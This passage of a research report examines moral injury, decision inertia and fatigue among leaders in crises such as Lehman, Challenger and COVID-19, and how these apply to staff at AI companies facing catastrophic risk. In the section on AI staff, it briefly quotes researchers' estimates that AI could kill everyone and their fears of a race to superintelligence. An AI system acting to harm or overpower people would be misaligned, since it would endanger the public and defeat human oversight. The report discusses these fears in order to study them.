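| Moral injury | Lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing what one holds to be deeply wrong | A year after the restart cost lives, the safety lead is still ashamed and avoids old friends |
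| Guilt | The painful belief that one has done wrong | An engineer remembers dismissing the alert that would have revealed the problem |
| Fear for oneself | Fear for one's own life, family, job or reputation | An official expects to face prosecution if the decision goes badly |
| Weight of responsibility | The burden of knowing that others depend on one's decision | A chief executive has until morning to decide whether to cut off a service that hospitals use |

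One event can cause several of these. Swedish veterans described their deployments for *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*. One veteran tried to have a badly wounded civilian woman flown to the camp hospital, but superiors refused, which is a clear case of moral distress. Another felt guilty that someone else had come to harm and wrote, "It should have been me".

Following the rules does not prevent moral injury. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* gives the example of health workers who ration life-saving treatment after a disaster. They may act exactly as medical ethics requires and still feel that they have betrayed their duty to care for the vulnerable. Legal protection might therefore ease an official's fear of prosecution but not any guilt they feel.

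### Why commanders keep deliberating

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes a dilemma that emergency commanders must be ready for. Terrorists have shot people in a railway station and may come back. Rescuers could be shot too if the commander sends them in, but the wounded could bleed to death if the commander holds them back.

When every option looks bad, people can keep deliberating without committing to one, which the psychologist Laurence Alison and colleagues call decision inertia. A commander thinks about sending the rescuers in, pictures them dying, turns to holding them back, pictures the wounded dying, and returns to the first option. The commander keeps comparing the options, with no new information, until it is too late to act. Unlike someone who avoids a decision by putting the problem aside, this commander is working hard at it and knows that delay is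 dangerous.

In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues (2015) studied stalled decisions during a two-day simulated disaster with 194 participants from 14 agencies, including police, fire and ambulance services. They recorded who communicated with whom, how often and about what. Five experts later reviewed the exercise to identify its critical turning points. Decisions tended to stall when they had no deadline, involved several agencies and lacked a shared overall goal. In those conditions, agencies communicated less with each other and more internally, and spent time seeking information they did not need.

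*Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences* (Power and Alison, 2017) draws on interviews with 12 police, 15 fire and four ambulance commanders. Each recalled a difficult real incident and went back through their decisions with the interviewer. The commanders wanted both to save lives and to prevent further harm, and they struggled when these goals conflicted. CREST adds that commanders worry about how others will judge them. This worry could make delay worse, because a commander who acts has a visible decision to defend, while the harm from waiting may be harder to trace to one person.

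Neither study timed delays directly. The experts in the exercise knew how events had unfolded, which makes it easy to see a turning point that was unclear at the time, and the interviews relied on memory. Power (2013) planned a stricter test, in which experts would first write a "gold standard" response to a simulated emergency and researchers would then check whether each participant made the key decisions late or not at all. This would measure delay better, although it assumes that the experts' timing is right.

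Leaders sometimes decide late because they don't recognise that there is a decision to make, rather than because of inertia. At London's Grenfell Tower in 2017, where 72 people died, the fire service kept telling residents to stay in their flats long after the fire was out of control. The public inquiry concluded that an earlier evacuation would probably have saved lives. It criticised commanders mainly for lacking the training to imagine that the building could fail in this way, not for agonising between two options. Encouraging such commanders to be decisive would therefore not have helped.

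### Acting too early to end the discomfort

People can also make the opposite mistake and decide too soon because they can't bear the uncertainty. In Giora Keinan's *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), students solved multiple-choice problems on a computer. Those who expected electric shocks were more likely to answer before looking at all the options. The problems weren't moral ones, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about moral pressure. But an executive who finally orders a shutdown may feel great relief, and could easily mistake it for a sign that the decision was right.

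Whether to wait depends on how much harm the delay does and what the leader might learn in the meantime. Suppose a security lead is inclined to shut a system down, and each hour of delay does two units of harm. There is a 10% chance that a log due in an hour will show that a shutdown would be a mistake, and avoiding that mistake would prevent 30 units of harm. Waiting then prevents an expected 0.10 × 30 = 3 units of harm and causes two, so the lead should wait. If the chance is only 5%, waiting prevents an expected 1.5 units, and the lead should act at once. If no new information is due, further deliberation can still improve a hasty analysis, but going over the same fears again does not help.

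Nobody can estimate these numbers accurately in a crisis, but leaders can still ask what they expect to learn, by when, and whether it could change their minds. If they can't name anything that could, they are probably stuck. They may be about to act too early if they expect important information within minutes.

British emergency services use the Joint Decision Model to structure such choices. Commanders gather information, assess the risks, check their powers and policies, consider options, then act and review the result. Because all the agencies follow the same steps, the model should help with the poor communication that Alison and colleagues observed. But the steps form a loop, so an anxious team could repeat them indefinitely. An AI company that adopted something similar would also need to set a deadline for each decision and agree what happens if nobody has decided by then. OpenAI's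 30-minute rule does both for alarms. Good rules may matter more as a crisis drags on, since the sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets relied more on rules and less on principle.

### How common moral injury is

Most research on moral injury concerns soldiers and, since the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers, who faced equipment shortages, high death rates and policies that kept dying patients from their families. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder* pooled studies of several occupations and found clinically relevant signs of moral injury in 45% of health professionals. This figure comes largely from the pandemic and its aftermath, since the questionnaire used was introduced in 2020. Other studies give very different rates.

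| Group | Had faced a morally troubling event | Scored above the threshold for moral injury |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals, pooled studies | 71% | 45% |
| Armed forces, pooled studies | 59% | not calculated |
| US veterans, health workers and first responders | 47% | 6% |
| Swedish veterans | 26% | about 0.4% |
| Animal care workers | 84% | 17% |

The highest rate in the last column is about a hundred times the lowest. Some of this difference may be real, because a hospital in a pandemic is very different from a peacekeeping mission. But the studies also used different questionnaires and thresholds, and the choice of threshold strongly affects the results. *Moral injury in animal care workers* applied thresholds published in 2025 that separate moral injury from moral distress. It classified a further 21% of workers as having moral distress, so a looser threshold could have more than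 doubled the rate of moral injury.

Many people who face a troubling event are not injured by it. Of the 504 Swedish veterans who reported one, eight scored above the threshold. In the US survey of 1,232 people, about one person had probable moral injury for every eight who had faced such an event. A headline that half of a profession is "exposed to moral injury" may therefore describe a group in which most people are well.

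Some estimates are hardly usable. For people who had themselves done something they believed was wrong, one pooled estimate was 20%, with a plausible range from 1% to 54%. The questionnaires also cover shame, withdrawal and loss of purpose, which are common in depression and post-traumatic stress. And people who are distressed about their work may be more willing to fill in a survey about it.

Moral injury can nevertheless be very serious. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* analysed the same US survey. After accounting for other mental health problems, it found that people with probable moral injury had about 3.4 times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts and 6.2 times the odds of ever having attempted suicide. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show that moral injury came first, and some of the attempts may have happened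 years before the troubling event. The association is still strong enough that an employer should never assume a morally distressed person is merely making a point.

### AI staff who fear their own work

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026 (Huamani, 2026). He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his full statement, which appears in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but thought they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

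Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Fear of a rival can therefore be a reason to take more risk.

Colleagues who had stayed agreed with parts of the warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees. If Marks is right, the people with the most authority in an AI crisis could also be among the most frightened. According to Newport,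 Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a dilemma that closely fits the definition of moral distress. Many safety researchers want to do what is right for the world but feel that their companies are trapped in a race. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton adds that many former colleagues at Anthropic are "terrified" by the risks of the systems they are building.

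Some of their fear is for themselves. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports Coxon's account of colleagues who were thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable. An employer could respond to such fears by, for example, providing security for staff and their families, but this would not help someone who believes the work itself is wrong.

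These accounts come from a few people who chose to speak, two of whom had just left, so they cannot show how common moral distress is in AI companies. The prevalence figures for soldiers and health workers cannot show this either, because those groups were mostly looking back at past events, while AI staff mainly fear a catastrophe that has not happened. Unlike soldiers on deployment, AI staff can also escape their situation by resigning, but this means they have to keep choosing to stay.

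### The dispute over staying or leaving

A month after Coxon's resignation, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on staff who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He argues in *Bengio* (2026) that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doubts that governments will regulate in time. He also rejects the idea that a company must win because only it would use the technology morally, a claim every company in the race can make.

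Bengio acknowledges good reasons to stay, especially that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and he invites the people he addresses to join this kind of work. His interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but readers should judge separately whether leaving a company helps and whether joining LawZero does.

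The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite serious concern about existential risk, partly for the chance to help design the character of its models. He thought this work suited his skills, and it matters more as the models become more powerful. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. This precaution is useful for anyone who wants to stay without depending on the company's success.

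Another argument for staying is that the world needs insiders who can raise the alarm. But companies may restrict the most alarming evidence to a few senior staff, and a warning needs to be clear enough for outsiders to act on. A person can also resign in protest only once, so someone waiting for the perfect moment may wait too long.

Coxon's case gives some support to each side. His resignation drew enormous attention, and leaving two months before his Anthropic shares vested made his warning more credible. Fortune (2026) argues that this protects him from the charge that he sought to profit from Anthropic, though he still held shares in OpenAI. But Hubinger and Marks also gave the warning weight, and they could confirm parts of it because they still worked at Anthropic. Others cannot expect the same attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts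 at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people. Earlier in 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left and cited conflicts over values (NDTV, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*).

The disagreement depends largely on two questions. One is whether a replacement would be less careful, which is more likely when a safety lead leaves than when one of many engineers does. The other is whether departures would make companies change course or only remove the people most likely to object. Neither question has a general answer, so the right choice probably differs by role. Benton took a middle course by leaving to assess AI companies from outside, at METR.

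The timing of a resignation matters more in a crisis. If a safety lead resigns on the tenth day of an emergency, there is no time to train a successor. Staff can also stay because they never decide whether to leave. Coxon told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, that many colleagues agreed about the risks but had an attitude of "almost resignation" and kept their heads down. Whether to leave is a choice between bad outcomes with no deadline, and the lack of a deadline was one of the conditions that made decisions stall in Alison and colleagues' exercise. Staff could write down in advance what would make them leave, and set a date to check whether it had happened.

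### Distress as impairment or as signal

An organisation could see a distressed safety lead as ill and in need of rest, or as a competent person reacting accurately to a real danger. Sending the lead home might protect their health but also remove the person most likely to stop a mistake.

Moral injury is a serious health risk. It can involve persistent shame, withdrawal from other people and loss of purpose, and it is linked to suicide. Someone in that state may also see danger everywhere or be unable to commit to a decision. If an organisation treats all distress as principled dissent, it may leave a sick person in a role that is making them worse.

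But distress can also have causes that medical treatment will not remove. *Moral injury and mental health in healthcare workers*, a study of staff at US veterans' hospitals, links moral injury to an organisation's culture and to working conditions that the organisation could change. Unhappy people may judge their workplace more harshly, so the link does not prove that the workplace caused the injury. Still, counselling a nurse who is distressed by unsafe staffing levels will not make patients safer.

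Calm does not prove good judgment either. Bengio admits he minimised colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. A company that treated calm as a sign of fitness could favour people who had avoided thinking about the risks.

Distress is weaker evidence of danger the more often it occurs when nothing is wrong. Suppose a planned restart has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The safety lead has a 60% chance of objecting in obvious distress if it is unsafe, and a 20% chance if it is safe. Such an objection raises the probability of danger from 10% to 25%. The restart is still probably safe, but the risk has more than doubled and deserves investigation. If the lead would object in distress to 55% of safe restarts, the same objection raises the probability only to about 11%. Even then, the lead may have found a specific fault that someone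 should check. Five people who object after reading the same memo provide much less evidence than five who reached the same conclusion independently.

Distress can be a sign of both illness and danger, and a person's health does not settle whether their warning is correct. An organisation should therefore deal with the warning and the person separately. It could write down what the person believes is wrong and what evidence would confirm it, then give the question to a rested reviewer who does not report to the executive who wants to go ahead. The reviewer should reply by a fixed time. If the person takes leave, someone else should take over the warning so that it is not dropped.

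If the review finds a real problem, the organisation has to change the plan or stop the work, and offering therapy instead would be a serious failure. If it finds none, the organisation should explain why and let the person who raised the warning appeal to the board or an outside evaluator. Someone who remains unable to sleep or work after a fair answer may need treatment or a different role. A clinician who does not report to management should be available for support from the start, and nobody should have to withdraw a warning to receive it.

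These reviews take time that a crisis may not allow, and a persistent objector could use up much of the reviewers' capacity. The organisation could limit repeat reviews to cases with new evidence. It could also check how often reviewers have agreed with a distressed employee, because if they never have, they may be dismissing concerns without seriously considering them.

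## Exhausted officials in financial, political and public-health crises

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of sleep loss, but they rarely involve senior leaders making real decisions. In past crises, presidents, ministers and central bankers made such decisions while working under great strain for weeks. Nobody can rerun those crises with the same people well rested, so it is hard to establish that exhaustion caused the decisions that turned out badly, even though participants often describe their exhaustion vividly.

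### What would show that fatigue changed a decision

Exhaustion and bad outcomes occur together partly because a worsening crisis causes both. When banks are failing, officials work late and their options get worse. Tired officials would therefore preside over more failures than rested ones even if fatigue did not affect their judgment.

Participants' own accounts are also unreliable. Officials write memoirs partly to defend themselves, so they may cite exhaustion as an excuse or as proof of devotion, or leave it out for fear of seeming unfit for the job.

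A convincing case that fatigue changed a decision would need three things:

1. A record of how much the person had slept or how long they had been on duty, made at the time or soon afterwards.
2. A known error, meaning a choice that was wrong given what the person could have known. A bad outcome is not enough, because a sound decision can turn out badly.
3. No better explanation, such as political pressure, legal limits, missing information or a view the person already held when rested.

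Fatigue could do serious damage without ever meeting this strict test, so a case that fails it doesn't show that fatigue was harmless. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that strain raises the chance of a serious error in a major decision from 5% to 8%. In 100 decisions, a strained team would make about eight serious errors and a rested team about five. If strain never prevents an error, it causes about three of the eight, but no one could tell which three. Any one of the eight would more likely than not have happened anyway.

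### The 2008 financial crisis

In little more than five weeks in the autumn of 2008, US officials took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, rescued the insurer AIG, asked Congress for $700 billion and began buying stakes in banks. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, recalls in the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History* that he and the leaders of the Federal Reserve had already been working "around the clock" since the middle of 2007. Phillip Swagel, then a senior Treasury economist, writes in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that weekend work became routine at the Treasury.

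The strain was sometimes physical. Paulson's memoir, *On the Brink* (2010), describes how badly he needed sleep at the height of the crisis. In the Miller Center's *The worst financial crisis since the Great Depression*, Josh Bolten, the White House chief of staff, remembers feeling so faint during a meeting on 25 September that he feared his head would hit the cabinet table. But none of these accounts records how much anyone slept.

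**Lehman Brothers.** The most disputed decision of the crisis came over the weekend of 13 and 14 September. Officials tried to sell Lehman to the British bank Barclays, but the deal collapsed on Sunday morning because a British regulator objected. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1.45 a.m. on Monday. Many economists believe its failure made the recession much worse.

Exhaustion probably does not explain the refusal to rescue Lehman. Paulson had already told colleagues on Thursday evening that there would be no public money for the firm, and had his press secretary leak this to reporters. His position was the same at the end of the weekend. According to Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Paulson feared the political reaction to another bailout, and officials underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do. On Saturday Paulson was at the New York Fed from about 7 a.m. to 9 p.m., a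 long day that still left time for a night's sleep.

Thursday is an imperfect comparison, because Paulson had already been working extremely hard for a year. A better one is the Fed's scheduled policy meeting on Tuesday 16 September. Three presidents of regional Fed banks, none of whom Ball places at the New York Fed that weekend, praised the decision to let Lehman fail. Only one president questioned it, saying it was too soon to know. The three who praised it may also have been tired, and approving a decision afterwards is easier than making it, but they reached the same judgment without having been through the same weekend.

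Fed officials say instead that the law prevented them from saving Lehman because the firm lacked enough collateral for a loan. Ball rejects this. He estimates that Lehman needed about $88 billion to keep operating for weeks or months, and had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending programme would have accepted. He also found no evidence that officials examined the collateral before the bankruptcy. Fatigue could not have affected the decision if the officials are right that they had no choice. Even if Ball is right, politics and a mistaken forecast are enough to explain it.

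The officials' accounts also changed over time. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had declined to commit public funds, and that investors had had time to prepare. He later said that he had always expected a catastrophe and had lacked the legal power to prevent it. If participants can revise even their accounts of whether they had a choice, their memories of how tired they were should also be treated with caution.

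The rescue of AIG doesn't fit easily with the idea that fatigue makes officials cling to a failed policy, which might be expected because people who have lost sleep struggle to adapt when conditions change. On the night of 14 September, Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, still thought it "inconceivable" that the Fed would help to save the company. He changed his mind after a conference call at 3 a.m. on 16 September, and persuaded Paulson later that morning. The Fed approved an $85 billion loan the same evening.

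Geithner reversed a firm position on AIG in the middle of the night, after days of intense work. The reversal does not prove that he was thinking clearly, because the turmoil after Lehman's collapse was a far stronger signal to change course than any in a laboratory task. AIG had first asked for help a week earlier, and a rested official might have changed course sooner. But anyone who blames fatigue for the decision on Lehman has to explain why it did not prevent the reversal on AIG.

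On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. One clause, which caused an outcry, would have barred courts and agencies from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. The House of Representatives rejected an expanded bill on 29 September, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by almost 9% that day. Congress passed an amended version on 3 October.

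Fatigue seems a likelier explanation for the brevity of the request, which Swagel calls a communications mistake, than for Lehman. Treasury staff had worked late into the night three days before they sent it, and tired people tend to neglect work that nobody is demanding, such as anticipating objections. But Swagel says the Treasury intended the text only as a starting point for negotiation, and the lack of a detailed plan dates from months before the late nights of September. Staff had written down the main options in March. In a published comment on Swagel's paper, the economist Luigi Zingales asks why six months of preparation had produced so little, and points out that the Treasury had lost many senior staff as the administration neared its end.

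### Whether rested officials would have chosen differently

Swagel argues that critics underestimate how few options the Treasury had. It could not force banks to accept government money, and he believes Congress would have refused if Paulson had asked at the start to buy stakes in banks. Keith Hennessey, who directed the National Economic Council, told the Miller Center that Congress would never have approved the rescue in May or June. Paulson finds it hard to imagine what he could have done differently even if he had been "clairvoyant".

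These claims suit the people who make them, as Swagel admits about his own account. Zingales objects that almost any choice can look like the best one available if its defender picks the right constraints. For example, the Treasury said it could not force banks to take capital, yet it persuaded the nine largest to do so in one afternoon. The officials had more freedom than they suggest, so their constraints do not rule out the possibility that fatigue affected their choices.

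What the same people missed before the crisis is stronger evidence. In July 2006, Paulson warned President George W. Bush that a financial crisis was overdue. When Bush asked what might cause it, Paulson talked about hedge funds and derivatives but not mortgages. Michele Davis, his press secretary, told the Miller Center that everyone assumed house prices never fell nationwide. The economist René Stulz, also commenting on Swagel's paper, says the worst failures came before Lehman's collapse, when regulators had more than a year of warnings and time to plan. Well-rested people can share a mistaken assumption, and sleep would not have corrected the one about house prices.

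If fatigue did harm in 2008, it was probably in details that neither law nor politics dictated. Swagel writes that the Treasury often failed to explain its actions, that nearly every step had side effects it had not fully foreseen, and that it promised $100 billion to each of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without proper discussion across the department. Similarly, the artillery teams kept answering urgent requests while neglecting preparation. But Swagel blames time pressure and "chronic disorganization", which would cause the same problems in a rested department.

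Behaviour under strain is just as hard to interpret. At the meeting where Bolten felt faint, politicians shouted at each other, and Paulson dismissed an idea from John Boehner, the Republican leader in the House, as dumb. Boehner refused to speak to him for weeks. Tiredness may make people less tactful, but personality and politics could also explain the behaviour. Journalists already described Paulson as forceful, and both presidential candidates were in the room six weeks before an election.

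### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In cold weather, rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets. The case is unusual because investigators asked the managers involved how much they had slept.

NASA had called off a launch on 27 January because of high winds. That afternoon, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the next morning would be extremely cold. In a teleconference that evening, they advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12°C). Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and reversed the advice over the engineers' objections. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident concluded that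 they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

Staff of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident interviewed participants in the prelaunch teleconference at two NASA sites and reconstructed their previous five days. In an appendix on human factors, the commission reports that certain key managers had slept very little the night before the teleconference, or had got up so early that they had been awake and on duty for a long time. The staff thought this might have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the discussion, but the commission deliberately drew no conclusion about whether work schedules had affected anyone's judgment.

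The Challenger case has a known error and a sleep record, though the record relies on interviews after the accident. But at least three other facts explain the error better than lost sleep does. Thiokol managers in Utah reversed the company's advice, and the appendix has no sleep record for them. The officials who gave final approval lacked crucial information that more sleep would not have given them. And NASA had been accepting the danger for months. It formally restricted launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, but the manager responsible for the boosters then waived the restriction for six launches in a row before Challenger.

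Fatigue might have mattered most in the decision not to pass the warning to more senior officials. Stanley Reinartz, NASA's shuttle project manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, told the Presidential Commission that he made this decision. After an initial call at 5.45 p.m., he thought that Thiokol was only raising questions, while his deputy heard a recommendation to delay. A tired manager could easily miss such a warning, but a rested one might have missed it too, because managers at Reinartz's level already believed that the boosters could fly safely with some O-ring damage.

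The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a similar view after years of archival research. According to a reviewer quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she studied many years of shuttle launches as well as the last 24 hours before the Challenger launch. She argued that NASA had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal. If so, the managers could have made this mistake even if they were well rested.

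### An error by tired launch operators

The strongest evidence in the appendix concerns a different shuttle, Columbia. On 6 January 1986, about five minutes before its scheduled launch, a faulty switch on a valve triggered error messages in the launch control centre. The operators misread them and pressed "Continue", when they should have overridden the automatic sequence and closed the next valve by hand. This drained 18,000 pounds (about eight tonnes) of liquid oxygen from the shuttle's fuel tank.

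Nobody noticed the loss of oxygen. The countdown stopped with 31 seconds left, and only because the loss had made an engine inlet too cold. If the team had waived the temperature limit and launched, the shuttle might not have reached its planned orbit.

The operators were 11 hours into their third consecutive 12-hour night shift, which had begun at 8 p.m. An incident report by Lockheed, the contractor preparing the shuttles, listed fatigue as a major cause. It also listed the design of the display, inadequate training, poor communication and too few staff. These could have caused the error without fatigue, so the case does not fully pass the test. But it comes closer than any decision by a senior leader in these crises, because the hours are on record, the correct action was clear and the investigators named fatigue as a cause.

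Long hours were common among the ground crews. During about four months around the Challenger accident, 169 of Thiokol's 429 employees at the launch site exceeded the company's limit of 20 hours' overtime a week, 480 times in all. One Lockheed electrician worked 50 night shifts in a row. But the Presidential Commission concluded that work at the launch site had played no part in the accident.

### The Cuban missile crisis

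In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and a small group of advisers spent 13 days deciding how to remove them without starting a nuclear war. Theodore Sorensen, one of the advisers, wrote in 1963 that he had seen fatigue dull the good sense of normally articulate people. In *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalled that some advisers seemed to lose their judgment under the pressure.

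This evidence is more direct than anything the participants said about 2008, because two witnesses describe a change in their colleagues' thinking. But neither identifies a decision that this change affected. The witnesses also had reputations to protect. Secret recordings of the meetings later contradicted parts of Robert Kennedy's account, including how consistently he had opposed an attack.

The crisis ended peacefully, so it offers no obvious final error for fatigue to explain. Good luck and Soviet restraint were partly responsible. Several features of the process may have helped too:

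- The president kept the discovery secret for almost a week, which gave his advisers time to change their minds. He later said that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours.
- He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely.
- The advisers split into groups to write up the main options, a blockade and an air strike, and then criticised each other's plans.

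These measures didn't give anyone more sleep, but they may have limited the damage from tired thinking by allowing time to reconsider and making it easier to disagree. Nobody can tell how much each one contributed, though they fit Suedfeld and Tetlock's finding that leaders' messages became more complex at the climax of this crisis. An AI company could also draw up competing plans, even in a crisis that left it only a day or two.

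### COVID-19

Illness can remove several leaders at once. On 27 March 2020, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that they had tested positive for COVID-19. The same day, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, began isolating with symptoms. Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, fell ill that weekend. Johnson entered hospital on 5 April and intensive care the next day, and the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, stood in for him.

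The UK's public inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the government had done too little, too late in the first wave, and criticised a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of government. Illness cannot explain the delay in ordering the first lockdown, because Johnson announced it on 23 March 2020, four days before the leaders tested positive. Their illness could only have affected later decisions, and its effects would be hard to separate from those of poor information and a dysfunctional team.

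The episode is better evidence of a weakness in staffing. People who make decisions together often share rooms, so an infection can spread through the group, and a deputy who attends every meeting may fall ill at the same time as the leader. People handling an AI crisis could infect each other too, even if the crisis itself didn't involve a disease, and secrecy could raise the risk by confining them to a few rooms.

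The pandemic also harmed public-health staff over a much longer period. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a spring 2021 survey of 26,174 US state and local public-health workers, 53% of whom reported recent symptoms of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or suicidal thinking. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey had no comparable pre-pandemic figure. By December 2020, journalists at the Associated Press and Kaiser Health News had counted at least 181 state and local public-health leaders who had resigned, retired or been fired since April. Some left because of exhaustion, but others faced threats or political conflict over masks and closures.

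This evidence shows that a long crisis can drive many leaders out of public agencies, but not that exhausted officials made worse decisions. Rest alone would not have kept officials who left because of threats.

### How strongly each case supports blaming fatigue

The table ranks the cases from the strongest support to the weakest.

| Case | Record of sleep or duty | Known error | Better explanation | Support for blaming fatigue |
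|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid oxygen error, 1986 | Yes, duty hours | Yes | Partly: display design, training and staffing | Moderate |
| Challenger launch, 1986 | Yes, for some NASA managers | Yes | Yes: missing information and long acceptance of O-ring damage | Weak |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | No, only recollections | No clear error | Not applicable | Weak |
| Lehman and the 2008 rescues | No, only recollections | Disputed | Yes: politics, law and mistaken forecasts | Very weak |
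| UK lockdown, March 2020 | Dates of illness, but not of fatigue | Yes, according to the inquiry | Yes: the decision came before the illness | None for illness |

The Cuban case ranks above the 2008 case because its witnesses say fatigue affected people's thinking, while Paulson's position on Lehman did not change over the exhausting weekend. That ordering is a close call. The top-ranked case involved console operators following a procedure at the end of a night shift. Their situation is closer to that of a security team answering an alarm than to that of a chief executive deciding whether to resume training.

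The ranking partly reflects which organizations kept records. NASA's contractors recorded working hours for payroll, but nobody monitored those hours for safety, so the Presidential Commission's staff had to go through 41,105 weekly timecards after the accident. Governments kept nothing comparable for ministers or central bankers. An AI company could log when its key decision-makers start and stop work, and record the reasons for each major decision when it is made. This would take a few minutes a day, although leaders might resist because a court or journalist could later obtain the log. Without such a record, an inquiry into a future AI crisis would again have to rely on what exhausted people remembered and were willing to admit.

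## Working conditions in AI organisations, and how hard to work in an emergency

Many of the people who would handle an AI crisis already work very long hours. The evidence about their hours and health comes from press interviews, a few public resignations and one small survey, none of which measured how well they made decisions.

### Hours at AI companies

Top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI laboratories were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week in autumn 2025, according to *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, by the Wall Street Journal reporters Olson and Bobrowsky (2025). Several researchers compared their situation to war. Two months earlier, *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) described weeks of 80 hours or more as becoming the norm at AI startups.

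In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Two accounts of these interviews differ on whether the longest working weeks were sustained. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that major development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic can last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work per week. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* reports that pushes sometimes lasted several weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period, which could mean a single week. Several such weeks in a row would be a different kind of strain from one, and the interviews do not establish how common either is.

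TechSpot describes four workers and gives no overall figure. One of them, a former technical employee of OpenAI, worked at least 70 hours most weeks and recalled regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Some people may therefore work long hours out of fear of losing their jobs as well as devotion to the work. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, said engineers often had to work through the night to deal with failing internal systems, and that his sleep and health had improved since.

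People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to journalists, and people who report very long weeks tend to overestimate them. But a true 90-hour week means almost 13 hours of work a day with no day off. Someone who also slept eight hours would have about three hours left for meals, travel, family and everything else. Probably few people who work that much sleep enough. An organisation whose staff already work 80 hours a week has few spare hours to draw on when an emergency begins, and some of them may already be short of sleep.

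### Stress leave and illness

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most advanced AI models from outside the companies that build them. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of its employees had taken leave or received counselling because of psychological difficulties. The report's sources were four people familiar with the matter, according to Lee (2026) in the Korean newspaper ETNews. The four cited intensive testing before each new model's release and the speed at which AI was improving and spreading. "Several" is too vague to give a rate, and the use of counselling may reflect good support from the employer. The report still matters because ministers would probably rely on this small team in a crisis.

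Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on AI, other threats to human survival, animal welfare and similar causes. He told 80,000 Hours that between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilt. About half (52%) said that psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness.

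That last figure is the closest this evidence comes to measuring performance, and it is the respondents' own opinion. People who were struggling may also have been more likely to answer. The strain may not be specific to work on catastrophic risks. In Greenberg's survey, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, while in a Nature survey of postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns.

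### Senior people who stepped back

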